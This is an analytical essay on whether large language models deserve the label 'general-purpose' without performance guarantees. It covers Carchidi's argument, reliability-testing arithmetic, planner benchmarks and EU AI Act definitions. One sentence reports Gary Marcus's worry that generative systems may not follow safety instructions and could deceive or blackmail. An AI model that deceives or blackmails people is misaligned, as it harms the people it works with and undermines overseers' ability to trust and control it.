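# General-purpose AI and performance guarantees: what the term should require and whether current models meet it

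## The argument that large models are not truly general-purpose

A general-purpose AI model is one that its maker offers for many different tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They take requests in ordinary words and respond with text or code, and increasingly they operate other software for the user. Companies sell them, and governments regulate them, as general-purpose models.

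A large model can write an essay, a working program and a summary of a contract within a few minutes, but its maker does not promise a level of performance on any of them. The summary may be sound nine times out of ten and omit the decisive clause the tenth time, and neither the maker nor the user can predict which attempt will fail. Buyers of aircraft or medical devices expect a performance guarantee, which is a justified claim that a system will reach a stated level of performance on a stated class of tasks under stated conditions. Vincent Carchidi argued in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed* that a model without such a guarantee falls short of what "general-purpose" should mean.

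### How a large model works, and why it takes any request

*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

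Training starts with pretraining, in which a network practices predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi 2026), a policy report for the New Lines Institute in Washington, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The dog chased the". If the network predicts "tree" and the text has "car", the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make "car" more probable after those words. Formally, the procedure looks for parameters θ that minimize the sum of −log p_θ(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole training text. A low sum means that the network predicts this text well on average, but the sum includes no term for truth and guarantees no minimum performance on any particular request.

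In principle, a model that predicts text well can do almost any task in words, provided a user can phrase the request so that the right answer is the most likely continuation. Hao's example is the string "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:". A good predictor will continue it with a valid Italian translation, because that is what most probably comes next. Nobody had to build a translation module or list the tasks in advance. Hao cautions that a good predictor is not guaranteed to perform tasks well, partly because the training text contains falsehoods, so a likely continuation can be false.

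A freshly pretrained model continues text and often fails to answer questions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, according to a glossary of AI terms from Harvard's Belfer Center, the model learns from many examples of tasks and correct responses. Developers then commonly give it tasks that a person or a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This post-training greatly improves performance on the kinds of task that developers grade, but people can still type any request. The task may be anticipated, meaning that the developer trained or tested for tasks of that kind, or unanticipated, and the model will produce an answer in either case.

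Repeated runs can differ because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step, sampling, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text and the model runs again. Suppose an answer depends on 20 such choices, and the most likely option has a probability of 95% each time. Only about 36% of runs (0.95 to the 20th power) would take the most likely option throughout. Each departure from it changes the text on which all later predictions are based. Many departures only change the wording, but some introduce errors, such as a wrong digit. A developer can suppress most of the variation by always taking the most likely token, but Carchidi reports in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a primer he wrote for his employer, Forecast International, that doing so has so far reduced accuracy. Even a completely repeatable model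 could give the same wrong answer every time.

### Carchidi's case

Carchidi is a defence industry analyst with a background in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. He wrote his essay "over two years into the generative AI boom", which means about December 2024 or later if the boom began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2026 policy report reworks much of it. He begins with chatbots that hallucinate (produce plausible but invented content), video generators whose people and objects violate the laws of physics, and self-driving cars that stop in the road when their surroundings are unfamiliar. He argues that all three systems lack a performance guarantee, by which he means that a system is reliable enough to deploy without regular human intervention or oversight, and that its reliability is consistent with the purposes for which the company markets it.

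Under the definition's clause about marketing, a company owes a guarantee for whatever purpose it markets a system for. If it markets the system as general-purpose, it has not limited the purpose, so the guarantee has no limit either.

In the 2026 report, Carchidi divides a guarantee into accuracy, meaning the outputs should be right for the intended application, and consistency, meaning the same input should yield the same output. A model can be consistent without being accurate if it gives the same wrong date every time. One that gives the right date on most runs is fairly accurate but inconsistent, and a user who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer came from one of the correct runs.

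"General-purpose", he writes, "might once have meant" that a system can faithfully execute any task a user gives it, at an expected level of performance. He names no earlier author who used the word this way, and in the 2026 version he adds "charitably speaking", so the remark is more convincing as a proposal for a strict definition than as a history of the word.

The 2026 version is more demanding still, because Carchidi extends the requirement to circumstances both "anticipated and unanticipated". One of his cases suggests why. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. The company halted operations for the day. Driving across the city was a thoroughly anticipated task, but the circumstances caused the cars to fail. Unanticipated tasks are a bigger problem, because nobody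 has tested the system on them even in ordinary circumstances.

The argument rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time or how hard a task it can manage, and reliability, which is how dependably it does what it is capable of. Carchidi thinks the industry has pursued capability and neglected reliability. He imagines a world in which air travel is possible but one flight in five crashes, which is too unreliable for an airline. As a present-day example, he cites a rule-based planning program that solved every puzzle in a block-stacking set on which OpenAI's far more versatile o1-preview made mistakes.

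Carchidi then accuses the companies of lowering their standard for release after deep learning took off in 2012, and of lowering it faster after 2022. He writes that developers would once have kept working on a model that hallucinated or froze until it could offer a guarantee. He gives the history in a later report. Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in mid-November 2022 and quickly withdrew it when it produced a stream of invented content. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also hallucinated but reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would largely be gone by 2025, but in April 2025 he was describing them as a source of creativity.

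Carchidi also draws on Mary Cummings, whose 2025 position paper argues against using generative AI to control weapons. Cummings uses the US Defense Department's Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic research (1 to 3) through testing in increasingly realistic environments (4 to 6) to integration in a working system (7 to 9). She points out that drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development, while generative AI had none and companies rushed it through the middle steps, where engineers would have learned from its early failures.

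This is reasonable evidence that testing was short, but weaker evidence that standards fell. Meta released Galactica and withdrew it only after the public had seen the results, so outsiders enforced the standard. ChatGPT's growth to 700 million weekly users by September 2025, which Carchidi also reports, could also be because people find plenty of use for a tool without a guarantee when mistakes do little harm. He concedes that most of this use is not safety-critical. The argument about the term "general-purpose" would be just as strong or weak if standards had always been low.

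### Marcus and Monroe

The complaint is older than chatbots, as Carchidi acknowledges. In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that is also used to build language models. The tenth was that engineers can fairly easily make such a system work in limited circumstances but can hardly guarantee that it will work on data unlike its training data. He repeated the researcher Léon Bottou's point that aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning has no comparable parts.

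Marcus also recalled a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks correctly copied the even numbers from training and some new ones, but failed on all the odd numbers. For 15, for example, the output was 14. The likely reason is that every even number ends in a binary 0, so the training data fit both "copy the number" and "copy the number but end in 0". The experiment doesn't measure today's models, which are vastly larger and learn from far more varied text. But it shows on a small scale that a model can succeed on every anticipated case and fail completely just outside them, without any sign of the problem in the training results.

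In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Don Monroe wrote in *Neurosymbolic AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that deep learning lacks the performance guarantees that are "customary in computer science". Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin gave him an example from banking software, where money that leaves one account must always appear in another. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed in the same article. He expected many of the known weaknesses to disappear once developers trained networks generically instead of for one task. Large language models get most of their training that way, which has made them broader but has not so far given them guarantees like those expected of banking software.

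In a New York Times article, the source of the passage *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025), Marcus wrote that the industry could not guarantee that generative systems would follow their safety instructions. He contrasted them with narrower systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and Waymo's driving software. He was worried about deception and blackmail, which a driving system has no way to commit. But the stalled cars in San Francisco suggest that a narrow purpose does not fully protect a system against unexpected problems.

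### The argument in three premises

Carchidi does not set out his argument step by step. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Whoever calls a model general-purpose promises an expected level of performance on any task a user sets it.
2. Such a promise earns trust only if a performance guarantee backs it.
3. Current models fail irregularly at tasks within their stated purpose.

Therefore current models are not general-purpose in this sense.

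Errors alone do not establish the critic's conclusion, because the expected level of performance might be a rate that allows some errors. Someone who expects 95 good summaries in 100 has no reason to object to five bad ones. For sensitive uses, Carchidi has a much higher rate in mind, 99.999%, but even that allows one error in 100,000. The critic therefore also needs the second premise, that nobody can vouch for any rate, high or low, on whatever task comes next.

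Evidence about how people use the word could defeat the first premise. Hao calls large language models general-purpose because they perform arbitrary tasks that users define, while warning that this does not imply good performance. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, from the newsletter joiningdots, judges the matter by breadth of application, as with electricity or the printing press, and a printing press does not have to guarantee good books to meet that test. Legal definitions and older uses in computing might also count against the premise. An opponent could also object that nothing can meet so strict a standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether even humans are truly general. They are criticizing the idea of artificial general intelligence, but the same question applies to the term "general-purpose".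 If no person can perform every task that comes along at an expected level, then nothing that exists is general-purpose in the strict sense. A defender of the strict standard could accept that and treat the word as naming an ideal.

An opponent can challenge the second premise with cases of well-placed trust without a guarantee. People trust a translator because of her record, and they trust a doubtful calculation once they have checked it. Defenders of Carchidi's argument would have to reply that a record on familiar tasks is weak evidence of performance on new kinds of task, and that checking is a form of human oversight that a guarantee should make unnecessary.

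Floridi (2025) also challenges this premise in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*. He proposes that a system can have provably error-free outputs only in a narrow domain that its designers have structured beforehand, and that a system able to handle rich and varied data must carry some irreducible risk of error. If he is right, and if a guarantee means zero errors, no broad system could ever satisfy the second premise. That could be a reason to drop the requirement or to stop making the promise. A guaranteed error rate above zero is compatible with the conjecture, but someone would still have to specify the tasks to which it applies.

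The third premise is empirical. It would be false if errors within the stated purpose had become rare enough to meet any reasonable expectation, or predictable enough for users to know when not to use the model. Much of Carchidi's evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have surpassed, so the premise needs support from more recent tests. A company might also deny that the errors fall within the stated purpose. Carchidi notes that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, warned in November 2025 against "blind trust" in the output of generative AI. The company could say that this warning is part of the stated purpose, which is for the model to draft and the user to check. The company would then break no promise when the model made errors, but the purpose would be limited to drafting for people who can check the result.

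## What a performance guarantee is

The critic's second premise is that a performance guarantee must back the promise implied by "general-purpose". People use "guarantee" to mean at least four different things, and a system can easily have one without the others.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every input that meets a specification. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program will return the same numbers in ascending order for any list of numbers, including lists nobody has tried. The proof doesn't cover a list with a word in it, because the specification allows only numbers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof can contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

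A probabilistic bound is an upper limit on the chance of failure for a task drawn at random from a task distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different tasks arise in some setting. For example, a bank might establish with 95% confidence that its software misroutes fewer than 1 in 100 of its customers' letters. The bound allows some errors and doesn't predict which letters will be misrouted. It also applies only to that bank's mail, because the same software might do much worse at a bank whose customers write mostly about mortgages.

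A failure rate estimated by testing is a best guess from a record of successes and failures. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, a statistical model estimated the average running time to the next failure at 289 time units. After the 130th, the estimate was 1,054. Such an estimate can be too high or too low because of luck in the tests, which a bound makes an allowance for.

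The last kind is a promise with a remedy, such as a warranty. A carmaker that offers free repairs for three years agrees to pay for breakdowns but doesn't claim they will be rare, and it can include the expected cost of repairs in the car's price. The offer is some evidence of quality, because frequent repairs would be expensive for the maker, but the remedy comes after the failure.

All four have the same parts, as these invented examples show.

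| Kind | Class of tasks | Level | Conditions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Any list of numbers | Always sorts correctly | The computer runs the program as written | As high as confidence in the proof and the formal description |
| Probabilistic bound | Letters to one bank | Misroutes fewer than 1 in 100 | The mix of letters stays the same | 95% |
| Estimated failure rate | Running one control system | One failure per 1,000 hours on average | Use resembles the tests | Depends on the amount of testing |
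| Promise with a remedy | Three years of driving | No defects, or free repair | Normal use and regular servicing | As high as confidence that the maker will pay |

In engineering, a system's operating envelope is the range of tasks and conditions in which it is claimed to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it includes a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. For an AI system, they want the envelope to specify the intended users, the distribution of inputs, the software tools the system relies on, the changes in context the developer expects and any hostile conditions. The evidence counts only while those conditions stay materially the same. If the developer changes the model, a prompt or a tool, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

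A proof, a bound or a well-supported estimate could meet Carchidi's test of whether a system can work without regular human oversight, if the level of performance it shows is high enough. A warranty alone could not, because refunding a subscription does little for someone who signed a bad contract after relying on a faulty summary.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run unlikely, conventionally one with a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

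n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula).

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality. They gave it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

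The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. About one in 20 systems that fail once per 1,000 trials on average would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure and pass. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Supporting the 99.999% reliability that Carchidi has in mind for sensitive uses would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

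The result is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for this pessimism, which compounds when people combine several such figures. If ten components each pass 3,000 trials, adding the ceilings gives a total failure rate of 1 in 100, which is probably much too high.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the tasks that users will bring. Running one contract through a language model 3,000 times measures how consistently the model handles that contract, but doesn't test it on others. Testers also need a way to decide whether each trial succeeded. A computer can check a sorted list instantly, but if a lawyer needs an hour to check each contract summary, checking 3,000 of them will take about a year and a half of full-time work.

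### Targets in aviation and process control

The best-known target, from aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. Older European certification guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, put the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the safety objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. Dividing that among an assumed 100 failure conditions, each capable of causing a fatal accident, gives one per billion hours for each condition.

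The number is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also report that the aviation target, the industry's most quoted figure, excluded software faults, although software is the part of an aircraft most like a language model.

Process control covers the equipment that runs chemical plants and similar installations. Its main safety standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and SIL 4 is the strictest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the SIL 4 requirement as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. That limit is 10,000 times higher than the aviation target, which doesn't necessarily make it more lenient because the units can differ. An emergency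 shutdown system, for example, acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers usually state its probability of failure per demand.

Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year. A shutdown system that fails on 1 demand in 100,000 would fail about once in 100,000 years, or roughly once per billion hours, which is close to the aviation figure. But by the 3/n rule, testing the shutdown system takes about 300,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, while testing the aircraft system takes about three billion flight hours without one.

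### Why testing cannot show very low rates

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, then at NASA, argued against such testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy of the system would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

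Reaching this level of reliability by finding and fixing bugs can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to about 0.0008. A flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second needs a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. On the observed trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

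Butler and Finelli's argument depends on how often a system has to act. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set such cases aside because real-time control systems don't work that way, but many uses of a language model do. A firm that consults a model ten times a day could run through years of requests in a short automated test, as long as it could also grade the answers automatically.

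Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours of clean running, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. A tester who can run the system for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million must have more or less believed that before the test.

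They then looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong prior belief. A company's good record helps a little. If its last 10 projects all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. This helps less than one would hope because some inputs are hard for every team, and the versions tend to fail on them together. Combining this evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest targets require.

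None of this rules out more modest claims. Looking back after some 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that other authors had wrongly attributed to them a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They had meant that each combination of a claim and a degree of confidence needs a certain amount of evidence, which may or may not be feasible to obtain. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt had shifted to whether the test itself was trustworthy, including the procedure that decides which outputs are correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

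Carchidi's 99.999% is well below the reliability levels that worried these authors. A developer could fairly easily run 300,000 automatically graded arithmetic problems or programming exercises, but it is much harder to choose 300,000 tasks that represent whatever users will ask next.

A widely used model goes through an enormous number of trials after release. This is how engineers know that some complex products are very reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, for example, were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But calculating a failure rate requires counting uses as well as failures, and Pan and colleagues point out that operators of AI systems rarely record how much use their incident reports are drawn from. Developers also replace models often, and some of the evidence about the old model then no longer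 applies.

### A planner and a language model

Carchidi contrasts o1-preview with Fast Downward, a classical planner. A planner takes a formal description of a starting state, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem, the actions are picking up and putting down single blocks, and the goal is a particular arrangement of stacks.

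The comparison he cites comes from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). This Arizona State University study tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week or so of its release, on 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The best earlier language model had solved 62.6% of the problems. O1-preview solved 587, or 97.8%, at an average of 40 seconds each. Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

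The researchers then replaced the names of the actions and objects with random strings, which leaves the logic of the problem unchanged. Fast Downward, which doesn't use the meanings of the names, again solved all 600 problems, while o1-preview solved 37.3%. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. The researchers also made 100 of the small problems impossible. O1-preview identified 27 of these as impossible and gave a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the same benchmark, found the same pattern in a package delivery domain, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with disguised names.

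Fast Downward's guarantee does not come from its perfect score. By the 3/n rule, 600 trials without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.5% on problems like those in the test. O1-preview failed 13 times, which supports a similar but weaker claim. If the 600 problems are a fair sample of small Blocksworld problems, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3.4% of such problems. Someone who needed no more than that could reasonably call it a guarantee, though the result for larger problems shows how quickly it would stop holding as problems grew.

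Fast Downward's main advantage is that its planning method supports guarantees. A planner is sound if it outputs only valid plans, meaning that each action is possible when it occurs and the goal is met at the end. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness holds for problems of any size, but only relative to the formal description. If the description omits that one block is glued to the table, the planner can produce a plan that is valid under the description but impossible to carry out. Completeness, where a planner has it, assumes enough time and memory, and large problems can need far more than anyone has. The planner therefore guarantees that any plan it returns is valid if the description is right, but not that it will return an answer by a deadline.

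Newer results show how much this qualification matters. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. The problems were much harder than the Arizona State set, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some solutions of over 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no outside tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. A separate program checked every plan the language models produced.

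| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, solved more problems overall than the best planner in the comparison. In Blocksworld, it solved 34 of 45, against 29 for Scorpion Maidu. It did worse in some other domains. It solved 36 of the 45 elevator problems, while all three planners solved all 45, and it solved 16 problems in planning routes for planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power. Still, the capability gap that Carchidi reported in 2024 has largely closed on this kind of problem, which makes his suggestion that a model like o1-preview should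 not count as planning at all much less convincing.

Planners and language models still differ in what they guarantee. A planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so the user knows it failed, but a language model that fails may return an invalid plan that looks valid. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues could discard the invalid plans because they had a verifier, a separate procedure that checks an output against a specification before anyone uses it. With a verifier, a user of Gemini would also receive only valid plans or none. But the check requires a formal description of the task, which a user who asks for help planning a wedding doesn't have.

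### Cars and aircraft

Carchidi's other examples of systems with guarantees are cars, aircraft and boats. He observes that a car engine runs on controlled explosions, yet most cars do not blow up unexpectedly. This is true within an operating envelope, the conditions the maker designed the engine for. These include a certain fuel, a range of temperatures and regular servicing, but not driving under water. The maker vouches only for the machine, because arriving safely depends largely on the driver.

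Aviation regulators specify the conditions their safety rules cover. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the main rule on system failures in large aircraft applies to approved operating conditions, on the ground and in flight, but not to aircraft in storage or under repair. The FAA also exempts some cabin safety equipment from the rule's failure requirements, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out the probabilities. It accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations for this equipment instead. Even an aviation regulator, therefore, did not require a probability where it could not define the range of situations.

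Mechanical engineers can also build a part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet and then trust it under ordinary stress. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning assumes a system behaves smoothly as conditions change, and software usually doesn't. It tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so passing a severe test doesn't prove that it will pass a milder one. If language models are similar, a model that summarizes a difficult contract correctly could still fail on a simple one.

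The comparison with cars and aircraft therefore supports a narrower demand than the one Carchidi makes of general-purpose models. Makers of cars and aircraft state an envelope of operating conditions and achieve a high level of performance inside it, but none promises an expected level of performance in all circumstances, anticipated or not. Carchidi's point about marketing still holds, since nobody sells a car as a vehicle for any purpose. But an AI company could answer it either by making its model more reliable or by stating an envelope.

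## What "general-purpose" has been taken to mean

The critic's first premise is that anyone who calls a model general-purpose promises an expected level of performance on any task. Whether that is true depends partly on what people mean by the term. They have used "general-purpose", or just "general", to describe machines that execute any program, technologies that spread through the whole economy, systems with no fixed purpose, systems that perform many distinct tasks competently, and systems with the breadth of a human mind. These meanings differ a good deal in how much reliability they imply.

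### Computers that run any program

In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation that another machine of its kind could, given coded instructions. A general-purpose computer is a physical version of this machine. Its owner can switch it from payroll to chess by changing the program, whereas a special-purpose machine, such as a tide predictor, can do only the task it was built for.

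For computers, "general-purpose" does imply reliability. A computer that ran almost every program but occasionally added two numbers wrongly would be defective. In 1994, after users learned that Intel's Pentium chip got certain rare divisions wrong, Intel eventually offered free replacements.

A computer's maker guarantees that the computer follows instructions. If a payroll program contains a mistake, a working computer will still run it as written and calculate everyone's pay incorrectly. A program specifies exactly what to do at each step, so anyone can in principle check whether the computer did it. A request such as "summarize this contract" doesn't specify the output exactly, and two lawyers might disagree about which clauses a good summary should include. A computer can also execute a language model's calculations correctly while the model gives the wrong date for a battle.

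### Technologies that spread through the economy

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving, and its users invent things that make it more valuable. This is the sense behind the comparison of AI with electricity and the printing press in the newsletter joiningdots.

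This meaning implies very little about reliability. Steam boilers exploded throughout the 19th century, often fatally, while steam power spread through industry and transport. Frequent failures can slow a technology's adoption, but it still qualifies if enough people find it worth using. The label also applies to a technology as a whole, so language models together might transform the economy even if every individual model were poor at most tasks.

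### Systems with no fixed purpose

European lawmakers needed a different meaning. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI by use, with strict duties for a system that screens job applicants and few for a spam filter. This works only if each system has an identifiable use. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that in August 2021 his organization, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned that the proposal did not address models that cut across the categories. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, took up the question in November 2021. The final deal of December 2023 included separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

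During the debate, Gahntz and Pershan of Mozilla proposed defining general-purpose systems as those that are supplied without a specific intended purpose and can serve many purposes, including ones the supplier did not foresee. The definition does not require a system to serve any of these purposes well.

Leaving a system's purpose open can still have legal consequences. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems. A provider that advertises its product for recruitment or legal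 research might not avoid this presumption by adding an exclusion to the terms of service.

This is close to Carchidi's view that a company owes a guarantee for whatever it markets a system to do, but the consequence of claiming too much is different. The provider would take on the duties for high-risk systems, including duties about accuracy, and its product would still be general-purpose. It could avoid those duties by clearly excluding the high-risk uses, that is, by stating an operating envelope.

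### Rival definitions

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) collects the definitions then proposed in the EU debate. The wording below is condensed.

| Proposal | What makes a system general-purpose | Required performance |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU, 2022 | The provider intends it for widely applicable functions, such as translation or speech recognition | None stated |
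| Gahntz and Pershan, 2022 | It has no specific intended purpose and can serve many | None stated |
| Engler and Renda, 2022 | Its training on very large datasets covers many tasks and makes it easy to adapt to more specific ones | None stated |
| Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022 | It can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, perhaps after adaptation, including some outside its specific training | It must accomplish them, but at no stated level |
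| Campos and Laurent, 2023 | It can accomplish a range of distinct, valuable tasks, including some outside its specific training | It must accomplish them, but at no stated level |
| Moës, 2022 | It scores above x% on an official EU test of generality | A pass mark, left open |

The Council's draft was so broad that Uuk and colleagues thought it might include linear regression, a statistical method that fits a straight line to data. They also cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% weren't sure.

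Gutierrez and colleagues required that the tasks include some for which the system "was not intentionally and specifically trained". The developer of a fixed-purpose system chooses its tasks before training it, whereas people find tasks for a general-purpose system after it has been trained. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict the next word, and people then used it to translate and write code.

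This definition is hard to reconcile with a demand for guarantees, because the tasks that make a system general-purpose are also the ones its developer is likely to know least about. The developer can test the system on some of these tasks after training, which makes them anticipated tasks, but nobody can test it on a use that no one has thought of yet.

Nearly all the proposals depend on counting distinct tasks or functions, so Uuk and colleagues considered four ways a regulator could count them.

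The first meaning is the number of tasks a system can do. That number depends heavily on how tasks are listed. O*NET, a database of US occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements but groups work into about 300 broader activities. It lists recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as separate tasks. Any list would also need constant updating as people invent new kinds of work.

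Counting tasks also doesn't measure how well a model does them. A basic autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the report would be very poor. The second approach therefore measures performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). A regulator would have to choose the benchmarks and decide what score is satisfactory on each task.

The third approach is adaptability, meaning how readily a system takes on a new task after seeing an instruction or a few examples. One example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. The game had one purpose, but players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities. The fourth approach is emergence, the appearance of abilities in larger models that smaller ones of the same design lack. Developers may discover such abilities only after training, so they cannot confine the model to a fixed set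 of tasks beforehand. But a system can be general-purpose without emergent abilities.

Uuk and colleagues recommended using the four approaches together, but they would classify a system as general-purpose if it passed the threshold on any one of them. Performance is therefore only one way to qualify, and a highly adaptable system could qualify even if its performance was mediocre.

They had a practical reason to be wary of performance thresholds, since a developer could deliberately fail the test to escape regulation. The problem would be much worse if lawmakers adopted the strict standard, under which a system is general-purpose only if it performs any task it is given at an expected level. The less reliable a model was, the more easily its maker could argue that the rules on general-purpose models didn't apply to it. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to define the term loosely, whatever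 it ought to mean to a buyer.

### The AI Act: competence in the definition, compute in the test

The final definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote in full. A general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers must also be able to build it into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the company puts the model on the market, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

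"Competently" sets some condition on performance, since it excludes the autocomplete program that can only write very bad reports. But the model need only be "capable of" competent performance, and something can be capable of a task without doing it reliably. A footballer who scores half her penalties is capable of scoring penalties. The article also requires only "a wide range" of tasks, so a model can do many others badly and still qualify.

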